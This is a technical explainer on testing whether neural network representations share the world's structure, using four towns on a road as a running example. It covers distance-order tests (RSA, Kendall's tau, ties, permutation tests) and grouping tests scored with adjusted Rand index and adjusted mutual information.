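# Testing whether neural representations share the structure of the world: order of distances, groups and item-by-item matches

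## What does it mean for a network's representation to have the structure of the world?

An artificial neural network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between the units until the outputs suit some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Each layer represents an input, such as a city's name, a colour word or a recorded vowel, as a list of numbers, or vector, which marks a point in a space. Researchers often find that the arrangement of these points resembles familiar relations among the things they represent. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that researches the internals of AI models, collects many cases. In language models, the months of the year lie on a loop and the years of history along a smooth curve. In image models, colours lie on surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness.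 Goodfire attributes these arrangements to training data that come from a structured world. Neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, so a model trained to predict those contexts places January's vector near February's and December's, and far from June's and July's.

Whether a network's points share the structure of the things they represent depends on what "structure" means. Researchers use two kinds of test, and a network can pass one and fail the other. In the first, they compare distances, checking whether ranking pairs from nearest to farthest gives the same order for the points as for the things. In the second, they treat the points and the things as collections of separate items and check whether the items match one by one or fall into the same groups.

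### From inputs to a table of distances

An *item* is anything that exists on both sides of the comparison, such as Paris, which is a city in the world and a vector for the city's name in the network. The *representation* of an item is the vector of activations that the network produces for it at a given layer. Two common measures of the distance between two such vectors u and v are Euclidean distance and cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √((u₁−v₁)² + (u₂−v₂)² + …). Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors and equals 1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), where u·v is the sum of the products u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The two measures can rank points differently by closeness. For example, (1, 1) is closer to (1, 0) than (3, 0) is by Euclidean distance (1 against 2), but farther by cosine distance (0.29 against 0).

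Measuring every pair among N items gives the *distance matrix*, a table with N rows and N columns. Since the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, it holds N(N−1)/2 separate numbers. One can draw up the same table for the world. Take four towns on a straight road, at kilometres a = 0, b = 1, c = 5 and d = 8:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
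| c | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| d | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The six pairs, from nearest to farthest, are ab, cd, bc, ac, bd and ad. *More than Correlation* (2023) did this for real countries. It compared geographical distances to three kinds of distance between vectors from two small language models, with the expectation that the three kinds would give different results.

The vectors of two systems can't be compared directly because the systems share no coordinate system, as Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) explain in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. One dimension of a network's hidden state has no counterpart in another network, let alone in a brain recording. Distance matrices can be compared because their rows and columns are items, which both systems share. Correlating two such matrices is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). The result depends heavily on which items are included. Khaous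 and Wisniewski compared speech models with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels and found that swapping some vowel categories for others, without changing their number, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 gap they were trying to measure.

What a network computes also doesn't determine the distances between its internal vectors. Suppose a layer's vector h feeds into a linear map W. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, pointed out that multiplying every h by any invertible matrix D and replacing W with WD⁻¹ leaves the output exactly the same but can change the distances between the vectors. Cain tried this on two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for photographs. Every prediction stayed the same, but the lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours changed.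 The overlap between old and new lists (shared members divided by all members of either) averaged 0.72 in both networks, which means that about eight neighbours in ten stayed.

The distances within a trained network can still be meaningful. Training settled on one of many sets of coordinates that would have worked, and the arrangement of points in it may still match the world's. But "the geometry of layer 7" always depends on a distance measure that someone chose, and that measure may be a poor choice. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) reports that most words in many language models lie in a narrow cone, which makes the distances between them less informative. Across four models from the BERT family, an older line of language models, the geometry of sentence vectors did not predict how well the vectors worked on a variety of tasks. A failure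 to match the world's distances is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

### Resemblance one level up

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the relations among inner representations should match the relations among the things they represent. They called this match a *second-order isomorphism*. The representation of a square need not be square, for example, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. An older theory, which goes back to Aristotle, held that an inner state represents a thing by resembling it. Second-order isomorphism avoids the obvious problem with that theory, which is that neither brain states nor activation vectors look like the things they represent.

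Shimon Edelman later built a theory of vision on the idea. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar (1997), in *Similarity, Connectionism, and the Problem of Representation in Vision*, argued that a system that keeps only the ranking of similarities between shapes can still classify shapes perfectly, because the ranking preserves the way shapes cluster into natural kinds. This claim holds for some ways of clustering but not others, as an example below shows.

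A distance matrix is a convenient way to record the relations between items. However, the definition of second-order isomorphism leaves open which relations have to match.

### Isomorphic in what respect?

In mathematics, an isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing that preserves structure in both directions, so the word has no content until the structure is specified. As a bare set, the twelve months can be paired with any other twelve things in 479,001,600 equally valid ways. If the months are evenly spaced points on a line from January to December, only two pairings with another such line preserve all the distances, the obvious one and its mirror image. If they are evenly spaced on a ring, with December next to January, twenty-four pairings with another such ring preserve the distances, twelve rotations and twelve reflections. A report that a network's months are isomorphic to the real ones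 could therefore be empty, or it could be a claim about a line or a ring. The line and the ring cannot both have the right distances, because January and December are at opposite ends of the line but adjacent on the ring.

The useful notion is a *structure-preserving map*, which pairs items with representations so that a chosen relation among the items also holds among their representations. Two choices of structure matter most here.

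A *metric space* is a set with a distance between every two members. The distance is zero only from a member to itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third member. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, define a feature, meaning a concept that a network might encode, as a metric space. A feature that is either present or absent is a space with one point, a hierarchy is a set of points with distances along a tree, and dates of the year form a circle. Cosine distance does not meet the definition, since for vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees the distance from the first to the third is 1, but the detour through the second is only about 0.29 + 0.29. The angle between directions does meet it. Because the angle always grows when cosine distance grows, a test that uses only the order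 of distances gives the same result with either.

A *topology* records only which sets of points count as surrounding a given point, not how far apart the points are. This is still enough to tell a loop from a line. In a *discrete topology*, every point has a surrounding set that contains only that point, so the points are distinct but no two are nearer to each other than any others. Any one-to-one pairing between two discrete sets preserves their whole structure, because there are no other relations to preserve.

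It follows that every finite metric space is topologically discrete, which is awkward for experiments because their samples are always finite. If we draw a circle around each member with a radius of half the smallest distance between any two members, no circle contains another member. For the four towns, a radius of half a kilometre is small enough. The topology of a finite sample, taken alone, therefore shows only which items are distinct.

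Researchers use the distances between vectors to find a loop or a curve inside a network. Modell and colleagues took vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, and isolated the part that concerns years. They linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured how far each year lay from 1900 along the resulting chain. The order of the years matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a Kendall's tau (a score of agreement between two rankings) of 0.97, and they took this as a sign that the curve and the time line share a topology. Strictly, the evidence concerns a continuous curve that the hundred points are assumed to sample, and they needed distances to reconstruct that curve.

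Recent years lay farther apart than early ones, and the spacing fit the logarithm of (2019 − year) much better than it fit the calendar, with a correlation that reached 0.99. On that logarithmic scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 span 0.41, more than twice the 0.18 spanned by the twenty years from 1900 to 1920. The representation therefore preserves the order of the years but not the order of the distances between them.

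Neuroscientists sometimes use "topology" for something richer. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) use it to mean the graph that links any two items closer than some threshold. With a threshold of 4.5 kilometres, the four towns form the chain a–b–c–d, their order along the road. With a threshold of 3.5 kilometres, only the links a–b and c–d remain. Knowing only that the towns are distinct isn't enough to recover either graph. Lin and Kriegeskorte treat the neighbour graph and the full distance matrix as two ends of a continuum. Between these ends, they set distances below a lower bound to 0 and distances above an upper bound to 1, and keep the gradations in the middle. They argue that noise swamps the smallest distances, and that moving two stimuli farther apart adds nothing once they are perfectly distinguishable.

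Grouping adds another structure. A clustering algorithm returns a *partition*, a division of the set into blocks such that every item belongs to exactly one. The partition doesn't distinguish between items in the same block. We can then treat the blocks, rather than the items, as a discrete set, in which each block is simply different from the others. For example, the partition {a, b}, {c, d} doesn't show whether town a differs from town b, or how far apart the two pairs of towns are.

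*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) tested the two pictures against each other. At each pass through the training data, it compared a language model's last-layer vectors with two templates. One template put inputs with different output labels as far apart as possible, so its only structure was the grouping by label. In the other, similarities followed the hidden semantic classes of the training language. Additional checks confirmed that the semantic signal was graded across labels and did not come only from inputs with the same label clustering together.

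### How strong a match?

The table lists the kinds of match roughly from most to least demanding. The right-hand column gives positions on a line that a network might assign to a, b, c and d. Each set of positions meets the standard in its own row but fails the one in the row above.

| What has to agree | Example positions of a, b, c, d |
|---|---|
| Coordinates: where each item lies | 0, 1, 5, 8 |
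| Distances up to scale: all distances, after multiplying by one constant | 10, 12, 20, 26 |
| Order of distances: the ranking of all pairs from nearest to farthest | 0, 1, 4, 6 |
| Neighbours: the k items nearest to each item | 0, 3, 8, 9 |
| Groups: the blocks {a, b} and {c, d} | 1, 0, 10, 9 |
| Bare distinctness: four different points | 0, 8, 1, 9 |

If towns a, b, c and d are placed at 0, 1, 4 and 6, the six distances between them are 1 to 6, which is the right order but not the right proportions. Placing the towns at 0, 3, 8 and 9 keeps the order of distances from each town to the other three, but makes c and d the closest pair instead of a and b. Placing them at 1, 0, 10 and 9 keeps a grouped with b and c with d, but makes d the second-nearest town to a instead of c.

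Coordinates can match only after someone supplies a translation between the two coordinate systems, typically by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a property such as latitude from the vectors. The difference between matching distances and matching only their order looks large for four towns but shrinks as more are added. A hundred towns have 4,950 distances between them, and when the towns fill a region densely, the ranking of those distances nearly determines the map, apart from its size, rotation and reflection. Requiring only that each item have a distinct representation is a weak test for any number of items. Knowing only that two items differ gives no basis for generalising from a familiar one to an unfamiliar one.

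Leaving ties aside, each kind of match in the list implies the next, down to matching neighbours. Below that, the list is no longer a single chain, and any formal ordering has to specify the clustering method first. Some methods use only the ranking of distances, and the argument of Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar holds for those. It does not hold for the popular k-means method, which chooses the groups that minimise squared distances to the group centres and so depends on the magnitudes of the distances. For example, the best k-means division of four points at 0, 10, 21 and 36 into two groups is {0, 10} and {21, 36}. If the last point moves to 41, the six distances keep their order and every point keeps its neighbours, but the best division becomes {0, 10, 21} and {41}.

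A network can also group items correctly without representing each one differently. If it gave Lyon and Marseille the same vector, a clustering test could still place both correctly in France.

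## How do you test whether the order of distances is preserved?

To test order with representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) recommended ranks for comparing computational models with brain scans, because a model may predict which stimuli produce similar patterns of activity without predicting how the scanner distorts the differences between those patterns. Using ranks also makes sense for artificial networks. Training doesn't force cities that are twice as far apart to have vectors twice as far apart, but we can still test whether cities that are farther apart have vectors that are farther apart.

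### From items to a score

The researcher first chooses the items, and this choice can determine the result, as Khaous and Wisniewski found with vowels. The main risk is that a second property correlates with the one under test. For example, if neighbouring cities on the list also share a language, a network that encodes only language will get many of the distances in the right order.

The researcher then runs each item through the network inside the same surrounding text, records its vector at a chosen layer, and builds two distance matrices, one from the vectors and one from the true distances. The true distances come from a source such as a map or people's ratings. The comparison uses only the entries above the diagonal, so that each distance counts once and the zeros on the diagonal, which are the same in every system, don't inflate the score.

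For N items this leaves two lists of M = N(N−1)/2 distances, with the pairs in the same order. Kendall's tau compares the lists two entries at a time. If the same entry is longer in both lists, the comparison is *concordant*, and if a different one is longer in each, it is *discordant*. M distances allow n₀ = M(M−1)/2 comparisons. With n_c of them concordant and n_d discordant, the basic version of the score, tau-a, is

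τₐ = (n_c − n_d) / n₀

It equals 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones.

Take the four towns at kilometres 0, 1, 5 and 8, and a network, model P, that puts them at 0, 1, 4.2 and 8:

| | ab | cd | bc | ac | bd | ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Model P | 1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 7 | 8 |

Six distances give 15 pairs to compare. Only one pair is in the wrong order, because cd is shorter than bc on the road but longer in P. So τₐ = (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. This error changes which town is closest to c, so it could affect how the towns are grouped more than it affects tau.

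RSA traditionally uses a different rank correlation, Spearman's ρ (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*), which is the Pearson correlation applied to ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M²−1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In model P two ranks are off by one, which gives 0.94. Pearson's r on the distances themselves is Σ(x−x̄)(y−ȳ) / √(Σ(x−x̄)² · Σ(y−ȳ)²), or 0.97 here. The three coefficients measure the same small error on different scales, so a tau of 0.87 in one paper can be as good a result as a ρ of 0.94 in another.

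The more important difference between scores is how much they let the two matrices differ. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) orders them from strict to lenient. For a perfect score, mean squared error requires the distances to be equal. The cosine similarity between the two lists of distances allows one overall scale factor, and Pearson's r also allows a constant added to every distance. A rank correlation requires only that the distances have the same order in both matrices.

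### Stretching without reordering

A rank correlation can be perfect even when the distances are heavily distorted. Suppose a network's distances are the square roots of the true ones. The six distances between the towns become 1, 1.73, 2, 2.24, 2.65 and 2.83. Their order has not changed, so tau is exactly 1, but the longest distance is now only 2.8 times the shortest, compared with 8 times on the road. The network's distances would still always identify the nearest town correctly, but travel times estimated from them would be badly wrong. Pearson's r is still 0.99, so it barely reveals the distortion either.

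Taking square roots also changes the shape. On a straight road, the distance from a to c is the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. After taking square roots, those two legs are 1 and 2, but the distance from a to c is 2.24 instead of 3. These distances don't fit a straight line, but they fit a road that makes a right-angled turn at every town. The road runs 1 from a to b, 2 from b to c, and 1.73 into a third dimension from c to d. By Pythagoras, a and c are √(1 + 4) = √5 apart, and a and d are √(1 + 4 + 3) = √8 apart, as required.

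A network can therefore turn a straight road into a staircase and still get a perfect tau. Each extra town takes one more dimension, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions has room for 1,001 towns.

### Ties

The world data often consists of categories instead of graded distances. Suppose towns a and b are in one country and c and d are in another, and we set the distance to 0 within a country and 1 between countries. Then ab ties with cd, and the four cross-border distances tie with each other, so 7 of the 15 comparisons between distances are ties.

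Tau-a leaves the ties in the denominator. A second version, tau-b, adjusts for them:

τ_b = (n_c − n_d) / √((n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tied comparisons in the first and second list. A network whose two shortest distances are ab and cd gets all 8 untied comparisons right. If none of the network's distances are tied, τₐ is 8/15 = 0.53 and τ_b is 8/√(8 × 15) = 0.73.

The choice can change which description of the world scores higher. Suppose a network's distances, from shortest to longest, are ab, cd, bd, ac, bc and ad, and we want to know whether kilometres or countries describe them better. The order of distances in kilometres matches the network's in 12 of the 15 comparisons and is wrong in 3. Grouping by country gives the right order in 8 comparisons and no order in the other 7.

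| Description of the world | τₐ | τ_b | Spearman's ρ | ρₐ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Same or different country | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The description based on kilometres scores higher on τₐ, but the one based on countries scores higher on τ_b and Spearman's ρ, because τ_b and ρ mostly don't penalise a description for the comparisons it leaves tied.

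Nili and colleagues showed that this can lead to the wrong conclusion. They simulated brain data for 92 images and 12 subjects from a known arrangement with clusters of animate and inanimate objects and further structure within those clusters. The true arrangement beat every alternative when they used τₐ, but two purely categorical models beat it by a statistically significant margin when they used Spearman's ρ. They recommend τₐ whenever some of the competing models predict ties. Otherwise, they consider Spearman's ρ a good alternative, and it is much faster to compute.

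Schütt and colleagues prefer ρₐ, the average value of Spearman's ρ when ties are broken at random. A formula gives this average directly, so ρₐ is faster to compute than τₐ, and it gives the same winner in the table.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) used τ_b instead of τₐ to compare rankings of language models, where two models can be equally good and a tie is the correct answer. When a tie only reflects a coarse description, I think the case for τₐ is stronger, but the highest possible τₐ can then be far below 1. Suppose a hundred cities are split evenly among ten countries, and the description records only whether two cities share a country. There are 450 distances within countries and 4,500 between them, so only 2,025,000 of the 12,248,775 comparisons are untied. A network that separated the countries perfectly would get a τₐ of 0.17, which looks like near-failure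 unless the researcher also reports the highest possible score.

### Could the match be an accident?

A hundred cities give 4,950 distances, but these are all computed from only a hundred vectors. If one city's vector lies far from the others, all 99 of its distances are long, so distances that share a city are not independent. The usual formula for the significance of a correlation assumes 4,950 independent distances, which would give chance correlations of about 0.014 in either direction. Real chance correlations are usually larger, so the formula makes weak matches look significant.

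Researchers avoid this problem by shuffling the item labels. They randomly reassign the network's vectors to the cities, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of labellings that score at least as high as the true one. Each shuffle moves a city's whole row and column together, so the shuffled matrix still describes the same set of points, including any outliers. Shuffling the 4,950 distances individually would destroy the dependencies among them. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* used 10,000 label shuffles to compare people's judgements of objects with activity in human and monkey visual cortex. It counted two matrices as related if the true correlation fell in the top 5 percent.

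The test needs enough items to give a small p-value. Four towns can be labelled in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match cannot give a p below 1/24, or about 0.04. Model P gets this lowest value because only the true labelling reaches 0.87. Nili and colleagues put the minimum at seven items, because six allow only 720 labellings. Their software requires at least 20 items.

A significant result rules out only the possibility that the two matrices are unrelated. It can't show that kilometres fit a network better than countries do, because shuffling simulates no relation, not two descriptions that fit equally well. To compare the two descriptions, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw a new set of items from the old one, allowing repeats, score both descriptions on it, and repeat the process to see how much the difference between the scores varies. Schütt and colleagues leave out the distance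 between an item and its own duplicate because every model would predict it correctly.

Scoring above chance is also weak evidence. Schütt and colleagues point out that even very different systems tend to have positively correlated matrices, because almost all of them represent nearly identical stimuli in nearly identical ways. They advise comparing each model with its rivals and with the *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the score that the true model would get on data this noisy. For cities, the obvious rival models are based on shared country, shared language and how often each name appears in text. If the map model gets a tau of 0.3 and clearly beats all of these, that is better evidence for a map than a tau of 0.5 that the shared-language model also reaches.

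### When the order fixes the map

A perfect tau means very little with only four towns. If the towns lie on a line in the order a, b, c, d, all 15 comparisons between distances follow from ab being shorter than cd and cd being shorter than bc. Towns at 0, 1, 1001 and 1003 have the same order of distances as towns at 0, 1, 5 and 8, so both would get a perfect tau.

The more items there are, the more tightly the order of their distances constrains their positions. Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved a result about this in 2014, which Arias-Castro (2015) builds on in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*. The 2014 result applies to points in a bounded, connected, open region of d-dimensional space that meets some further conditions, when we know only which of any two distances is longer. As the points fill the region more and more densely, this information determines their positions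 up to shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling the whole set (a similarity transformation).

The theorem concerns a limit, so it doesn't establish how accurate the map is for a given number of points. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) proves optimal bounds on how fast the error shrinks as points are added on a line, but offers only computational experiments for higher dimensions.

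How much of an arrangement can be recovered also depends on the kind of comparison. If we know only which of any three points is the most central, we can rank points on a line, up to reversal, but we can't determine their spacing, according to *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016). But in a plane, an algorithm used the same kind of information to recover an arrangement of 100 points almost perfectly.

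The guarantee fails if the region has a wide gap. For example, two stretches of road might each be a kilometre long and packed with towns, with more than a kilometre of empty country between them. Every distance across the gap is longer than every distance within a stretch, and widening the gap adds the same amount to all the distances across it. So the order of distances is the same whether the gap is 2 kilometres or 2,000, however many towns there are. Items that fall into well-separated categories have the same problem.

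It also fails if the network can use more dimensions than the world. The theorem compares arrangements in the same number of dimensions, so it does not cover the square-root staircase, which adds a dimension for every town. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a perfect tau alone does not show that it contains a straight road or a flat map. The researcher also has to show that the vectors for these items lie close to a line or a plane. *Recovering metric from full ordinal information* (2015) explains that if the distances fit no finite-dimensional Euclidean space, even the question of uniqueness has to be formulated differently.

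Finally, the theorem assumes that every comparison is correct. Real networks get some wrong, and a tau of 0.87 carries no such guarantee.

### Comparisons around one item and between separate pairs

Kendall's tau mixes two kinds of comparison. One compares two distances from a single item, the anchor (is c nearer to b or to d?). The other compares the distances within two pairs that have no item in common (are a and b closer together than c and d?). Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) score the two kinds separately in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*. Their Triplet Similarity Index (TSI) is the share of anchored comparisons that have the same result in both systems, and their Quadruplet Similarity Index (QSI) is the same share for comparisons between separate pairs.

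Four towns allow 12 anchored comparisons and 3 between separate pairs. Model P's only mistake is anchored at c, so its TSI is 11/12 and its QSI is 1. Without ties, Soares and colleagues show that the two scores combine into Kendall's tau:

(τ + 1)/2 = 4/(N+1) × TSI + (N−3)/(N+1) × QSI

For model P this gives 0.8 × 11/12 + 0.2 × 1 = 14/15, the share of comparisons that agree.

The share of anchored comparisons falls quickly as items are added, to only 4 percent with a hundred cities. Ordinary RSA then depends almost entirely on comparisons between pairs with no city in common, such as whether Lima and Quito are closer together than Oslo and Rome. If the TSI fell from 1 to 0.9 while the QSI stayed the same, tau would drop by less than 0.01. The TSI itself is therefore a better test of whether each city has the right neighbours.

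The TSI can be perfect even when the QSI is poor. Soares and colleagues take two tight pairs of points, far from each other, for example at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and move the last point to 101. Each point still ranks the other three in the same order, so the TSI is 1. But the second pair, which was wider than the first, is now equally wide, so distances in the two neighbourhoods no longer share a scale. Two of the three comparisons between separate pairs become ties, and the QSI drops to 1/3.

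Without ties, both indices average one half for two unrelated arrangements, whatever the number of items or dimensions. This constant baseline is an advantage over centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that compares the inner products of vectors. In simulations by Soares and colleagues, CKA for unrelated sets of random points covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, depending on the number of points and dimensions. This dependence complicates comparisons between models of different widths.

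Outliers also have limited influence on the two indices. In another simulation, the researchers moved 2 percent of 1,000 points by increasingly large distances. The TSI stayed around 0.94, while CKA fell almost to zero.

For large sets, you can estimate the TSI from a random sample of triplets. About 18,400 triplets give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 percent confidence, regardless of the number of items.

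All these scores count every comparison equally, which may not be right. Lin and Kriegeskorte suspect that differences among the largest distances are mostly peculiar to an individual brain or network. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (Wang and Hu, 2026) instead links the closest points first, raises the distance threshold step by step, and compares only the order in which separate groups merge. This discards most of the ranking and makes the test more like a test of grouping.

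### Simple features and hidden confounds

A few dimensions can determine most of the score. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum over dimensions, so a dimension with ten times the spread of another contributes a hundred times as much on average. If a layer's widest dimension tracks word frequency, the ranking of distances will mostly reflect frequency, even if distances in the other dimensions closely match those in the world.

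One can rescale every dimension to the same spread, but this also magnifies dimensions that contain only noise. Another option, which Schütt and colleagues support, is to compute a separate distance matrix for each feature, fit a weight for each matrix on some of the items, and test the weighted sum on the rest. A good result then shows that some reweighting of the features puts the distances in the right order, though the network's own distances may not be in that order.

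Simple features can dominate in the same way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes small networks trained to output two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even were less similar to each other under RSA than each was to a network that computed only simple linear features. If RSA tracked computation, the first two should have been the most similar. Results with cosine distance were similar, so changing the distance measure does not easily solve the problem.

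Systems that work differently can also have the same matrix. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that recognises animals and one that registers only the colour of the ground could then order the distances in the same way. Adding cows on sand and camels on grass would separate them. This standard reply to the objection is a good one, but it works only against confounds that someone has thought of. It also doesn't help when the confound is not in the items. A network that had memorised the distance between every two towns and one that calculated it from coordinates could give identical matrices for any choice of towns. RSA can support a claim about how a network arranges its items, but other evidence is needed to show how the network produces that arrangement.

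Networks that compute the same function can also get a low similarity score, so a low score is weaker evidence of a difference in function. Cain changed the distances inside a network without changing any of its outputs, but did so by hand. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that ordinary training can have a similar effect. When the inputs have a symmetry, many different codes serve the network equally well. Some keep the underlying factors apart and others mix them completely, so their similarity matrices differ. Random variation in training, or a penalty on activity, can produce sparse codes that drift over time, and the similarity matrix changes with them. The same happened in networks trained on images, where the symmetry was not obvious.

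A partial remedy is to train the same network several times from different random starting points and compare each copy's matrix with the average of the others, much as neuroscientists estimate a noise ceiling from several subjects. If the copies agree with each other no better than they agree with the map, the mismatch with the map may come from random differences between training runs and is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

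## How do you test whether the same things are grouped together?

Many things belong to categories but have no agreed distances between them, such as a robin (a bird) and a chair (a piece of furniture). For such items, researchers use a *group test*. They sort the representations into clusters without using the categories, then measure how well the clusters agree with the categories.

The researcher extracts vectors from the network in the same way as for RSA, then picks a clustering algorithm and, usually, a number of groups. The researcher uses the categories only to score the resulting groups, which is the main difference from training a probe. A probe learns a boundary from labelled examples and can find one that runs through a dense region of points, whereas a clustering algorithm uses only the points' positions.

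### Forming the groups

The popular *k-means* algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the squared distances between the points and their group centres.

The algorithm's final grouping can depend on its starting centres. Model P puts the four towns, which are at kilometres 0, 1, 5 and 8, at 0, 1, 4.2 and 8. If the centres start on a and d, town c is 4.2 from a and 3.8 from d, so it joins d. The algorithm settles on {a, b} and {c, d}, with a sum of squares of 7.72. If the centres start on b and d, town c is only 3.2 from b, so it joins b. The algorithm then stops at {a, b, c} and {d}, even though this grouping has a higher sum of squares, 9.63.

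Researchers usually run k-means from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest sum of squared distances between points and their group centres. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) used ten starts to sort a small language model's vectors for 68 words into six groups. It repeated the test with Ward's linkage, which builds groups by merging smaller ones.

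*Single linkage* is the simplest merging algorithm. Every item begins as its own group. At each step the algorithm joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest together, and it stops when the desired number of groups remains. On the real road it joins a and b (1 kilometre apart), then c and d (3 kilometres), which leaves {a, b} and {c, d}. In model P it also joins a and b first, but then bc (3.2) is shorter than cd (3.8), so c joins a and b, leaving {a, b, c} and {d}.

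With a good initialization, k-means finds the true groups in P, but single linkage does not. Both algorithms work as intended, but they use different criteria. When points lie on a line, single linkage forms two groups by splitting at the widest gap, which in P is between c and d. K-means looks for compact groups, and {a, b}, {c, d} is the more compact division. If a paper reports results from only one algorithm, they may therefore reflect the choice of algorithm rather than the structure of the representation.

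### Scoring the agreement

Clusters have no names, so the researcher can't count correct answers. The *Rand index* is instead the share of item pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both. Single linkage on P matches the true groups on three of the six pairs, ab (together) and ad and bd (apart), so its Rand index is 3/6, or 0.5.

A score of 0.5 is no evidence that the network groups the towns correctly, because any division of the four towns into three and one scores 0.5, whichever town is left alone. The problem gets worse with many groups, because most pairs are apart in both groupings even if the network groups items at random. If a hundred cities belong to ten countries of ten cities each, a random division into ten groups of ten has an average Rand index of 0.83.

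The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of items that cluster i shares with category j, let aᵢ be the size of cluster i, and let bⱼ be the size of category j. A group of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Adding these up over the clusters gives A, the number of pairs that the network puts together. Doing the same for the categories gives B, and for the overlaps nᵢⱼ it gives T, the number of pairs together in both. With M = N(N−1)/2 pairs in all, the version that Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, credit to Hubert and Arabie is

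ARI = (T − AB/M) / (½(A + B) − AB/M)

AB/M is the expected value of T if someone shuffled the items among the groups without changing the size of any group, because the network puts A pairs together and each would also be together in the world with probability B/M. The numerator is the amount by which T exceeds this chance value, and the denominator is the amount by which it would exceed it if the groupings were identical. Identical groupings therefore score 1, shuffled ones average 0, and a score below 0 means less agreement than expected by chance.

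For single linkage on P, T = 1, A = 3, B = 2 and M = 6, so AB/M = 1 and the ARI is exactly 0. Four towns can be split into two pairs in three ways. The true split scores 1 and the other two score −0.5 each, so the average is 0, as it should be. But a third of all random splits into pairs are perfect, so four towns are again too few for a real test.

*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) applies the same correction to a different measure. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category:

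MI = Σ (nᵢⱼ/N) log₂( N nᵢⱼ / (aᵢ bⱼ) )

The uncertainty in a grouping is its entropy, H = −Σ (aᵢ/N) log₂(aᵢ/N), which is 1 bit for two equal groups. Writing H(U) for the entropy of the clusters and H(V) for that of the categories, the adjusted score is

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½(H(U) + H(V)) − E[MI])

E[MI] is the average mutual information over all shuffles that keep the group sizes. The chance that cluster i and category j share exactly n items in such a shuffle is C(bⱼ, n) × C(N−bⱼ, aᵢ−n) / C(N, aᵢ), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. Weighting the terms of MI by these probabilities and adding them up gives the average without any actual shuffling.

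In P's single-linkage clusters, MI is 0.31 bits. Every shuffle also gives 0.31 bits, so the AMI is 0. Without the correction for chance, dividing MI by the average entropy gives a *normalised mutual information* (NMI) of 0.34, which looks like modest success. NMI can be more misleading in larger examples. If an algorithm put each of the hundred cities in its own cluster, the NMI with the ten countries would be 0.67, although no cities are grouped together. The AMI and ARI would both be 0. Experiments in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) showed that the NMI of random groupings changes with the number of groups, so the same NMI can indicate different levels of agreement.

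They also showed that ARI and AMI are two members of one family. For a number q,

score = (Σnᵢⱼ^q − E[Σnᵢⱼ^q]) / (½(Σaᵢ^q + Σbⱼ^q) − E[Σnᵢⱼ^q])

Setting q = 2 gives the ARI, and letting q approach 1 gives the AMI. The exponent of 2 gives large groups more weight in the ARI. A category of 100 items contributes 4,950 pairs and a category of 10 only 45, so a network could scramble the small category and barely lower its ARI. Romano and colleagues therefore recommend the ARI when the true categories are large and equal in size, and the AMI when they are uneven and some are small.

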